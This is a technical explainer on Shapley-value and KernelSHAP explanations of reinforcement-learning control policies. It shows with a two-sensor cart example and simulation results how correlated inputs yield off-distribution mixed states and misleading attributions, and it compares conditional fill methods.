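# Shapley-value explanations of control policies when the inputs are correlated

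## Shapley values, KernelSHAP and the inputs of a control policy

KernelSHAP explains a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a predicted house price or the torque that a controller sends to a motor, by dividing credit for it among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It divides the credit according to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing out the proceeds of joint work.

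Researchers have since applied such explanations to learned controllers for traffic lights, power systems and simulated cars. To measure what one input contributes, KernelSHAP replaces other inputs with values recorded at other moments, regardless of the inputs it leaves unchanged. But physics and the controller's own behaviour correlate the inputs, so the resulting combination is often a state that never occurs.

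A controller's *policy* is the function that maps the observed state to an action, and it is now usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns the policy by trial and error. At each step it observes the state and acts, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The aim is a high *return*, the sum of all later rewards, possibly discounted. The policy receives the state as a list of numbers, the *state features*, such as joint angles, velocities and distances. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, by Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, uses simulated machines of typical size. The one-legged Hopper has 11 inputs and 3 motor torques as outputs, and the four-legged Ant has 27 inputs and 8 torques. Each torque needs its own explanation, with one number per input, so a full explanation of the Ant's action at one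 step has 27 × 8 = 216 numbers.

### The Shapley value

Take $n$ players and a function $v$, the *characteristic function*, which gives the payoff that any group of them would obtain by working together. Such a group is a *coalition*, $S$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. The bracket is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ stand ahead of $i$ when all $n$ players line up in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average of what $i$ adds over every possible order of arrival.

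*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. Let $v$ be 1 for a coalition that can pass the motion and 0 otherwise. Any two parties can pass it together, but no party can pass it alone. With three players, the weights in the formula are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either single party and 1/3 for joining both. Party C adds 0 when it joins nobody or both other parties, and 1 when it joins only A or only B, so its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for A and for B, so C has as much voting power with 2 seats as each of the others has with 49.

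Shapley proved that this is the only division rule to satisfy four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so nothing remains undistributed.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

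Beechey and colleagues describe the null-player condition as a consequence of the other three. This is a mistake, because an equal split of the total among all $n$ players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity but gives a null player the same share as every other player. The null-player condition is therefore a separate requirement. It is defined in terms of $v$, so whether an input that the network ignores counts as a null player depends on how one defines $v$.

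### A policy with some of its inputs missing

To explain a policy, let the state features be the players and let $v(S)$ be the policy's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Write $f$ for the policy, taking one output at a time (such as the mean torque or the probability of one action), and $x$ for the state being explained. Then $v(N)=f(x)$, but the policy doesn't define $v$ for smaller coalitions, because the network needs all its inputs to produce an output. The Hopper's 11 inputs form $2^{11}=2048$ coalitions, and the policy fixes the value of only one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) notes that machine-learning models are not coalitional games by default. Anyone who wants to compute Shapley values for the policy must therefore choose how to define $v$ for the remaining coalitions.

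Beechey and colleagues advise against training a separate policy for every coalition, because learning may fail when the agent sees only part of the state, and a policy that solves a different problem is poor evidence about the original. If each absent input is instead replaced with a fixed placeholder, such as zero, a network that never learned to read zero as "unknown" will treat it as a measurement. A joint angle of zero, for example, describes an actual posture. The choice of placeholder also changes the attributions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with an input for gender, which can be coded either way round. With an all-zeros baseline, gender gets a share of 0 under one coding and −10 under the other, for the same person and an equivalent model.

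The usual way out is to average the output over many replacement values. With $\bar S$ for the absent inputs and $X$ for a randomly drawn state, the two common definitions are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad X_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)$$

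The marginal and conditional definitions differ only in where the replacements for absent inputs come from. For a policy, Beechey and colleagues take $p$ to be the steady-state distribution, which describes how often each state occurs while the policy is running. The marginal definition draws the absent inputs from all of these states, while the conditional definition draws them only from states in which the known inputs have their current values. Many papers call marginal attributions "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional ones "on-manifold".

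The two definitions both give $f(x)$ when every input is known and the policy's average output when none is. Marginal and conditional Shapley values therefore distribute the same total and can differ only in how they divide it among the inputs.

Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all functions of the known inputs, the conditional definition approximates the policy with the smallest mean squared error, so $v(S)$ is the best guess at the action given those inputs. It is hard to compute because it needs a conditional distribution for every coalition, and we seldom know even a few of them. The marginal definition needs only a set of recorded states.

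### KernelSHAP step by step

That pile is the *background data*. Engelhardt and colleagues collect theirs by running the trained agent for ten episodes, which yields 10,000 states for the walking machines and about 1,700 for a simulated lunar lander. They then reduce these to $B$ rows. KernelSHAP then explains a state $x$ as follows.

1. Draw a set of coalitions. Each is a string of $n$ ones and zeros, $z$, with a one for every known input. By default SHAP, the Python package that implements the method, evaluates $2n+2048$ of them. That covers all 2048 for the Hopper, but only 2102 of some 134 million for the Ant.
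2. Fill in the absent inputs. For each coalition, copy the background rows and overwrite the known columns with the present values $x_S$.
3. Run the policy on every mixed state and average the outputs:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

4. Fit a linear model $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_j \phi_j z_j$ to these averages by least squares, giving each coalition the weight

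$$k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

5. Read off the coefficients. The intercept $\phi_0$ is the policy's average output over the background data, and $\phi_j$ is the attribution of input $j$.

The weight $k$ is the *Shapley kernel*. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values exactly when it uses this kernel and includes all coalitions. The kernel gives more weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full than to those in between. For the Hopper, a coalition of one input has weight 1/11, 126 times the weight of a coalition of five. For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero, so their weight is infinite. This is equivalent to two constraints, $\phi_0=v(\emptyset)$ and $\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)$. An implementation can impose them directly or replace the infinite weight with a large constant such as $10^6$, as Aas, Jullum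 and Løland (2019) suggest in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*.

Explaining a single state of the Ant with 100 background rows takes about 210,000 runs of the policy, which is a reason to keep the number of rows, $B$, small. To measure how this affects accuracy, Engelhardt and colleagues computed attributions for 1000 states on six simulated machines with $B$ between 1 and 100, and compared them with attributions from 1000 rows. When they picked the rows at random, the error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt B$. When they used the centres of $B$ clusters, the error was smaller and usually fell faster. For the Hopper, their fitted curves put the error at 100 rows near 0.05 standard deviations of the action for random rows and near 0.014 for cluster centres. They judge that 5 rows are already enough. Because the reference attributions also come from KernelSHAP, the experiment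 shows how fast the estimate converges to the marginal value, but not whether the marginal value is the right thing to compute.

One default setting can distort an explanation more than a small background set does. Since version 0.47, the package keeps only ten inputs per explanation unless the user changes the option. On the Ant, the other 17 of the 27 inputs then get an attribution of zero, even if the policy uses them.

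### Where independence enters, and what it breaks

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation, $\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S]$, which is the conditional characteristic function above. They then rewrite it as an average over the absent inputs given the known ones, and in the next line drop the conditioning, with the remark "assume feature independence". (An optional further line assumes that the model is linear and replaces the absent inputs with their means.) KernelSHAP uses the formula without the conditioning, so it computes marginal values, which equal the conditional values in the definition when the inputs are independent.

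Aas and colleagues point out that the assumption affects only the estimate of $v(S)$. The sampling of coalitions, the kernel and the regression would work equally well with any other estimate, so they could repair the method by changing only how the missing inputs are filled in. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the method needs no such repair, because the marginal expectation is the better choice in its own right. Its experiments use the package's KernelExplainer to compute that expectation.

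It is easy to overstate what the fill destroys. A controller for a pendulum commonly receives the angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, together with the angular velocity. The squares of cosine and sine always sum to 1. Suppose the pendulum is upright and at rest, (1, 0, 0), and the background data consist of two rows, (0.6, 0.8, 2) and (−0.8, 0.6, −3). Copying whole rows and overwriting the known columns gives these mixed states:

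| Known inputs | Mixed states | cos² + sin² |
|---|---|---|
| velocity | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| cosine, sine | (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −3) | 1 and 1 |
| cosine | (1, 0.8, 2) and (1, 0.6, −3) | 1.64 and 1.36 |
| cosine, velocity | (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0) | 1.64 and 1.36 |
| sine | (0.6, 0, 2) and (−0.8, 0, −3) | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| sine, velocity | (0.6, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 0, 0) | 0.36 and 0.64 |

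When cosine and sine are both absent, their values come from the same background row, so they describe a real angle. When both are known, they keep their present values, which also describe a real angle. When one is known and the other is absent, the pair falls off the unit circle and corresponds to no angle. The method breaks the link between known and absent inputs but keeps the links among absent inputs. With three inputs, the kernel gives equal weight to the six coalitions that are neither empty nor full. Four of these split cosine and sine, so two thirds of the weight in the regression falls on physically impossible states.

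States that pass the circle test can also be off-distribution. A pendulum can pass through the upright position at speed, as in (1, 0, 2), but a policy that always brakes on the way up will never bring it to that state. The network still returns a number there, which training had little or no chance to correct. Beechey and colleagues hold that an attribution can no longer be interpreted once it rests on the policy's response to an invalid state.

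A cruder fill would draw each absent input separately from its own column of the background data. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) calls this the product of marginals and lists it as the rule of an older method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII). Even when both the cosine and the sine are absent, this fill could combine the cosine 0.6 of one row with the sine 0.6 of the other, a pair that no pendulum angle has. Some descriptions of KernelSHAP read as if it worked this way. For instance, Engelhardt and colleagues write that each absent feature is filled with a random draw from its column of the background matrix.

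The evidence suggests that KernelSHAP fills in missing inputs by copying whole rows of the background data, rather than by filling each column separately. *Explaining by Removing* gives the joint distribution of the absent inputs as the SHAP package's default, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes KernelSHAP as drawing from the joint distribution, "in a slightly different way from QII". The package's documentation is less explicit. Its entry for KernelExplainer describes replacing a missing feature "with the values it takes in the background dataset", which could mean either method. In its entry for Independent, the component that fills in tabular inputs, the number of filled samples equals the number of background rows, as it would if the code copied them. In *SHAP Computation*, Sankaran (2026) wrote a short version of KernelSHAP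 that copies whole rows and compared it with the package on a five-input model. The attributions nearly match (−3.9995 against −4.0058 for one input), but the test inputs were generated independently, so filling each column separately would also have given a close match.

Chen and colleagues call the whole-row assumption milder than the one behind the product of marginals, because it requires the known inputs to be independent of the absent ones but doesn't require the absent ones to be independent of each other. This is true for any single coalition, but a Shapley value uses every coalition, and if every possible group of inputs is independent of the rest, then all the inputs are independent of each other. Copying whole rows therefore makes the mixed states more plausible without enlarging the set of problems on which marginal and conditional values must agree. It also preserves the relationships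 among absent inputs exactly only when the rows are recorded states. A cluster centre is an average, and the average of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which both lie on the unit circle, is (0.6, 0), which lies inside it. Cluster centres, which gave Engelhardt and colleagues the smaller error, can thus break relationships between inputs that random rows would have kept.

The assumption is easy to miss in practice. The SHAP documentation describes a related tool, SamplingExplainer, as working "under the assumption of feature independence", but the entry for KernelExplainer has no such sentence.

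### Why a controller's inputs are correlated

Aas and colleagues remark that features in real data are very rarely statistically independent. In control, there are specific reasons to expect strong dependence.

Some of the correlation between a policy's inputs comes from geometry. The joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its hand, so a policy that receives both gets the same information twice, in different units. The cosine and sine of an angle are a simpler example. In a walking robot, contact with the ground adds another constraint, because the hip, knee and ankle cannot move independently while the foot is planted.

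Redundant sensors also produce correlated inputs. Engineers fit two encoders to one joint so that the machine keeps working if one fails, and while both work, their readings agree to within noise. Neighbouring beams of a laser scanner are also correlated, because they usually hit the same wall at nearly the same distance.

Engelhardt and colleagues stress that reinforcement-learning data are not independent draws, since each state depends on the one before. This dependence is between the rows of the background data. It need not make the columns dependent, but it does when the policy's input includes some history, such as the last few sensor readings or the previous action. A robot's position a hundredth of a second ago nearly determines its position now, so keeping the old reading while replacing the new one produces an input in which the robot has jumped across the room.

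Feedback is the source of input correlation specific to control. If a mobile robot's policy sets its speed in proportion to its distance from a wall, speed and distance will lie close to a straight line in any recording. This correlation comes from the policy rather than the mechanics, since the same robot under a policy that did not slow it down near the wall would sometimes be ten centimetres away at full speed. Background data recorded under the original policy contain no such state, but KernelSHAP constructs one every time it holds the short distance fixed and takes the speed from a row recorded in the middle of the room.

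This correlation comes from the policy, not the robot's hardware, so retraining alone can change it. If the new policy brakes later, the steady-state distribution shifts. This changes the background data, the average action $\phi_0$ from which every explanation starts, and the values used to replace absent inputs. The attributions for a given state can then change even if both policies choose the same action there.

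## Two sensors that always agree: a worked example

An invented machine with two inputs is small enough to show by hand how much off-distribution states can matter. A cart balances a pole, and the pole carries two tilt sensors. Each reads +1 when the pole leans right and −1 when it leans left. The pole leans each way half the time, and the sensors always agree. The policy $u(x_1,x_2)$ turns the two readings into a force on the cart, with positive numbers pushing right:

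$$u(1,1)=1,\qquad u(-1,-1)=-1$$

The cart is never in any other state. The network would return a force for any pair of inputs, including (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the motor never applies the forces for those two pairs.

Suppose someone uses KernelSHAP to explain the state (1, 1), with one background row for each real state, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). There are four coalitions:

- With neither sensor known, the mixed states are the background rows themselves, so $v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12[1+(-1)]=0$.
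- With only sensor 1 known, overwriting the first column gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), so $v(\{1\})=\tfrac12[1+u(1,-1)]$.
- With only sensor 2 known, overwriting the second column gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so $v(\{2\})=\tfrac12[1+u(-1,1)]$.
- With both known, $v(\{1,2\})=u(1,1)=1$.

Each sensor joins first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so the Shapley value of sensor 1 is

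$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\bigl[u(1,-1)-u(-1,1)\bigr]$$

The same calculation for sensor 2 gives $\phi_2=\tfrac12-\tfrac14[u(1,-1)-u(-1,1)]$, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\phi_1-\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[u(1,-1)-u(-1,1)\bigr]$$

The real states determine the total credit, which is 1. The split between the two sensors depends entirely on the policy's output in two states that never occur. Computing more won't help, because the calculation already uses every coalition, and the background data contain every real state in the right proportion.

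### Three policies with the same behaviour

The table gives the coalition values for three policies that satisfy the two equations above. The last row gives the conditional values, which are the same for all three.

| Policy | $u(1,-1)$ | $u(-1,1)$ | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sensor: $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
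| Averaging: $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Amplifying: $5x_1-4x_2$ | 9 | −9 | 0 | 5 | −4 | 1 | (5, −4) |
| Any of them, conditional | not used | not used | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

These policies apply the same force to the cart at every moment and collect the same return. Yet KernelSHAP gives sensor 1 all the credit under one policy, half under another, and five times the total under the amplifying policy. A reader who saw the attributions (5, −4) would conclude that sensor 2 pushes hard to the left and sensor 1 only just overcomes it, but in operation the force never exceeds 1 in either direction.

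Attributions can be far more extreme than (5, −4). For any number $t$, the policy $t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_2$ acts correctly in both real states and gets the attributions $(t,\,1-t)$. This agrees with Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent inputs, in which each attribution is the input's weight times the input's difference from its mean. Here the means are 0 and both readings are 1, so the attributions are the weights. Every pair of numbers that adds to 1, including (1000, −999), is therefore the KernelSHAP explanation of some policy that balances the pole exactly the same way.

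An even split does not show that the off-distribution outputs are harmless. If the policy returns 9 in both impossible states, the two outputs cancel in the Shapley formula and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5), even though $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 5.

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general pattern behind the example. If the inputs satisfy an equation in all real data, that equation can be rearranged into an expression that is always zero on real data. Adding a multiple of this expression to a model changes none of its real outputs. For the cart, the expression is $x_1-x_2$, and the amplifying policy is the one-sensor policy plus $4(x_1-x_2)$. For the pendulum's cosine $c$ and sine $s$, the expression is $c^2+s^2-1$. Adding ten times this to the torque leaves every real action unchanged but raises the output by 6.4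 in the mixed states with cosine 1 and sine 0.8.

In the conditional calculation, knowing that sensor 1 reads +1 leaves only the state (1, 1), so $v(\{1\})=1$, and likewise $v(\{2\})=1$. Whichever sensor joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. This calculation never uses the impossible states, so policies that agree on the real states must get the same attributions. Frye and colleagues make this argument for models in general and illustrate it with two networks that nearly always agree on census data.

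The calculation is this easy only because the rule linking the sensors is known exactly. For most controllers, someone would have to estimate the conditional distributions with a second model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts validating that model as part of the extra work.

### Why training leaves these outputs open

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network according to what happens in the states the controller visits. The cart never visits (1, −1), so no reward depends on $u(1,-1)$, and an output of 9 there does not reduce the reward. The network's output in that state is a by-product of its architecture, its initial weights and the changes training made to those weights in response to other states.

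We can trace this exactly for a linear policy $u=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight by a common factor times that weight's input. Because the two inputs are always equal, both weights change by the same amount at every step, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its random starting value. Training can adjust only the sum, which it brings to 1. A network that starts with weights (0.3, −0.1) ends with (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts with (−0.1, 0.3) ends with (0.3, 0.7). These weights are also the KernelSHAP attributions, so which sensor appears more important depends on the random numbers used to start training. Weight decay, a common option that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would gradually move the weights and attributions towards an equal split, but again for a reason unrelated to how the cart behaves.

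Statisticians had already studied the same problem in permutation importance, a simpler tool that shuffles one input's column across the rows of a data set and measures how much the model's error grows. The shuffle separates values that occur together, as KernelSHAP does when it fills in absent inputs. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that this forces the model to extrapolate, returning outputs in regions where it had little or no training data. In their example, a medical model has inputs for pregnancy and gender, and the shuffle would evaluate it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They add that some implementations of Shapley values have the same structure and can mislead in the same way.

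One of their experiments resembles the cart example. They generated data in which the output is $x_1$ plus a little noise and $x_2$ has no effect, but the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. They then trained 100 small neural networks on such data. All the networks had learned the same relationship, but their outputs differed from one another much more away from the training data than near it. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, showed a more systematic error. Away from the training data, their predictions depended on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

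In a larger simulation with ten inputs, Hooker and colleagues gave five inputs the same true effect and correlated two of the five at 0.9. Permutation importance for both networks and forests ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. When they generated all ten inputs independently, the rankings were correct.

In the simulation, linear models ranked the inputs correctly even at a correlation of 0.9, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that permutation methods mislead only when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. The cart looks like a counterexample because all three of its policies are linear, but its sensors are more strongly correlated than the simulation's inputs. At 0.9, two inputs still differ often enough for the simulation's 2,000 observations to determine each coefficient separately. When two sensors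 always agree, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so even a linear model could produce any output when the sensors disagree. Redundant sensors on a real machine differ only by noise, so they are closer to the cart's sensors than to the simulation's inputs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model's prediction at such inputs as "undefined in a deeper sense". The network still outputs a definite number, but neither the task nor the training gives any reason for it to be that number rather than another.

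### What the conditional values conceal

KernelSHAP's three answers describe real differences between the networks. The one-sensor policy reads only sensor 1, as (1, 0) indicates. If sensor 2 jams at −1, the cart behaves as before, but if sensor 1 jams at −1, the cart pushes left whenever the pole leans right, and the pole falls. The conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) whether the policy reads one sensor or both, so they can't help an engineer decide which sensor to protect. They also don't show that the amplifying policy responds to a jammed sensor with nine times the normal force.

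Frye and colleagues say that conditional values measure how much a model depends on the information in each input, rather than on the input as a term in its formula. Both sensors carry the same information, so they get equal credit. The marginal calculation instead treats each reading as something one could set by hand without changing the other. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), that interpretation is one reason the marginal definition has become dominant, and the most widely used software packages implement it. Researchers still disagree about whether an input that the model never reads should get any credit.

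Hooker and colleagues distinguish between summarising one fixed function, which they call a "model audit", and using a trained model to learn about the relationship behind the data. The right summary for an audit depends on its purpose, whereas in the second task extrapolation produces errors. The values (5, −4) are exact as an audit of the amplifying network, but using them to explain why the cart is pushing right at this moment relies on forces of 9 and −9 that the cart never applies.

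If sensor faults are the concern, testing for them directly is simpler. Running the policy on (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives the two forces, whereas the Shapley values reflect only the difference between them. A policy that returns 9 in both states would be just as dangerous when a sensor jams, yet KernelSHAP gives it the same (0.5, 0.5) as the averaging policy. Once faults occur in operation, these states are no longer off-distribution, so a designer can include them in training.

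### Why the attributions still add up

People often check an explanation by adding up the attributions, because the efficiency condition, which Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy", requires them to sum to the force in the explained state minus the average force. Here the force in the state (1, 1) is 1 and the average force is 0, so the attributions should sum to 1. They do for all three policies, since 1 + 0, 0.5 + 0.5 and 5 − 4 all equal 1.

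They could not fail. Written out in full, the two attributions are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\emptyset)+v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\emptyset)-v(\{1\})+v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

The impossible states enter only through $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, which cancel when the two lines are added. The sum is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\emptyset)$, the force in the present state minus the average force over recorded states, and both terms come from states that do occur. With more inputs, the values of all coalitions except the empty and full ones cancel in the same way, so replacing them with random numbers would not change the sum of the attributions.

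KernelSHAP also constrains its regression to match this total, however badly the regression fits the other coalitions. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the credit has gone to the right inputs.

Another common test replaces an input and records how far the output moves, since important inputs should move it most. In the state (1, 1), the amplifying policy applies a force of 1. Changing sensor 1 to −1 lowers the force by 10, to −9, and changing sensor 2 to −1 raises it by 8, to 9. Counting the rise as a negative fall, the changes are 10 and −8, in the same proportion as the attributions, 5 and −4, so the explanation appears to pass perfectly. But these results come from running the policy on the same two impossible states, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that an apparently good score on this kind of test can be due to a model's erratic behaviour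 on unrealistic inputs.

People may not notice the problem either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several kinds of Shapley value, including one that uses the product of marginals, which produces even more impossible combinations than KernelSHAP. The analysts in the study rated that version the clearest.

A useful check must compare the mixed states with the recorded ones. For the cart, KernelSHAP builds four mixed states when it holds exactly one sensor at the reading being explained, and two of the four do not appear in the background data.

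## Simulated data with known correlations: how large the error is and how to reduce it

With two sensors and two real states, one can list every mixed state and see which are impossible. This does not work with ten continuous inputs, because almost every mixed state is new and is more or less unlikely rather than impossible. Aas and colleagues therefore used simulated data. They chose the input distribution, computed the conditional Shapley values from it, and measured how far KernelSHAP's attributions were from those values.

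In these simulations, error means distance from the conditional Shapley value. If it were measured from the marginal value instead, KernelSHAP would be nearly exact and the alternatives would be wrong. There is a separate dispute about which standard is right.

### How the error changes with correlation

Most of the experiments have three inputs. The simplest uses Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, where every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, between 0 and 0.98. The output is $x_1+x_2+x_3$ plus a little noise, and the model is a linear regression. Other versions use skewed, heavy-tailed inputs or inputs that form two separate clusters. A second model is a sum of three step functions, fitted with XGBoost, a package that adds up many small decision trees.

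In each setting, Aas and colleagues trained ten models on 2,000 rows each and explained 100 new states per model. They evaluated all eight coalitions instead of a sample, so there was no sampling error from this step. They measured error as the absolute difference between the estimated and true attributions, averaged over inputs and states.

With Gaussian inputs and the linear model, KernelSHAP was accurate at $\rho=0$, but every alternative beat it once $\rho$ exceeded 0.05. They show the results as curves, but for this case a short calculation gives the size of the error. KernelSHAP's attribution for input 1 is $x_1$. For the conditional value, knowing one input moves the best guess for each of the others to $\rho$ times that input, and knowing two moves the guess for the third to $\rho/(1+\rho)$ times their sum. Putting these guesses into the Shapley formula gives

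$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}-\phi_1^{\text{marg}}=c\left(x_1-\frac{x_2+x_3}{2}\right),\qquad c=\frac{\rho\,(3+2\rho)}{3(1+\rho)}$$

and the average size of this difference is $c\sqrt{3(1-\rho)/\pi}$. The table compares it with the error for a model with weights (3, 0, 0), which Aas and colleagues did not test.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
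| Error, weights (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Error, weights (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

At $\rho=0.5$, the error for the first model is nearly 40% of the average size of its KernelSHAP attributions, which is 0.80. The error falls as $\rho$ rises further, because three nearly identical inputs with equal weights get nearly equal credit under either definition. The second model's error keeps rising, even though its output is almost the same as the first's when $\rho$ is close to 1. The simplest simulation is therefore a mild test at high correlation. A trained network has no particular reason to spread its weight evenly over redundant inputs.

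### Four ways to draw the absent inputs

The alternatives differ from KernelSHAP only in where the values of the absent inputs come from.

The Gaussian method estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs from the training data. For each coalition it splits them into known and absent parts and computes

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

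It then draws the absent inputs from a Gaussian with this mean and covariance, runs the model on each draw together with the known inputs, and averages the outputs. For example, if two inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the first is 2, the method draws the second with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19, whereas KernelSHAP draws it with mean 0 and variance 1.

This method has two weaknesses for controllers. First, a covariance matrix captures only linear relationships. The cosine and sine of a pendulum's angle have zero correlation if the pendulum spends equal time at all angles, so the method fills in the sine as if the cosine carried no information about it. When both are absent, it draws pairs that lie off the unit circle, whereas KernelSHAP would copy a real pair. Second, if two sensors always agree, $\Sigma_{SS}$ has no inverse for any coalition that contains both.

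The Gaussian copula method relaxes the assumption about each input's own distribution:

1. Replace each value with a normal score, $\Phi^{-1}(\hat F(x))$, where $\hat F$ gives the share of training values at or below $x$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.
2. Apply the Gaussian formulas to the scores and draw scores for the absent inputs.
3. Convert the drawn scores back to the original units.

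A distance that is never negative in the data is then never negative in the samples. The dependence between inputs is still modelled as Gaussian, so this does not help with the pendulum.

The empirical method assumes no shape at all. It goes back to KernelSHAP's recorded rows, but favours those that resemble the present state:

1. For every training row $x^i$, compute a distance on the known inputs only, $D_S=\sqrt{(x_S-x^i_S)^T\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-x^i_S)/|S|}$.
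2. Turn the distance into a weight, $w=\exp(-D_S^2/2\sigma^2)$.
3. Keep the heaviest rows until they hold most of the total weight, for instance 90%.
4. Copy the absent inputs from those rows, overwrite the known ones with their present values, run the model and take the weighted average.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how similar a row must be to count heavily in the average. With a very large $\sigma$, all rows count equally and the method becomes KernelSHAP. With a very small $\sigma$, the average depends on a few rows and is noisy. Aas and colleagues either chose $\sigma$ with a statistical criterion, which is slow, or fixed it at 0.1. The method can approximately follow the pendulum's circle, since rows with a cosine near 1 have a sine near 0. The match isn't exact because the method still overwrites the known values. For example, a row with cosine 0.98 and sine 0.20 becomes (1, 0.20),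 whose squares add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

Rows that match the present state are common for two inputs but rare for eight. The combined method therefore uses the empirical fill for coalitions of up to three known inputs, and the Gaussian or copula fill for larger ones.

### Which fill came closest

In the three-input experiments, the Gaussian fill was best for Gaussian inputs, and the empirical fill was best for inputs that formed two clusters, especially when the clusters were far apart. KernelSHAP was worse than all the proposed fills in every setting except Gaussian inputs with almost no correlation.

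One of the ten-input experiments used skewed, heavy-tailed inputs and the step-function model. Aas and colleagues chose its parameters to resemble a set of bank data. In this experiment they also tested TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for models built from decision trees, whose developers say it accounts for some of the dependence between inputs.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
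| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.307 |
| Combined, empirical and copula | 0.236 |
| Combined, empirical and Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best combination cut KernelSHAP's error to about a sixth of its original size. Even the plain Gaussian fill cut it to a third, although the data here aren't Gaussian. None of these simulated distributions has an exact constraint like the pendulum's circle, so the results don't show how well the Gaussian fill would work under such a constraint.

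The bank data have 28 inputs, such as an account's average and lowest balance over a year, which an XGBoost model uses to predict who will default on a mortgage. The true conditional values are unknown, so Aas and colleagues measured how far the filled-in rows were from their ten nearest training rows. When the absent inputs were strongly correlated with the known ones, the combined method's rows were clearly closer to real customers than KernelSHAP's. The two methods did equally well when the only known input was nearly uncorrelated with the rest. The choice of fill also changed the explanations. For one customer, the variability of the credit-account balance raised the predicted risk under one method and lowered it under the other.

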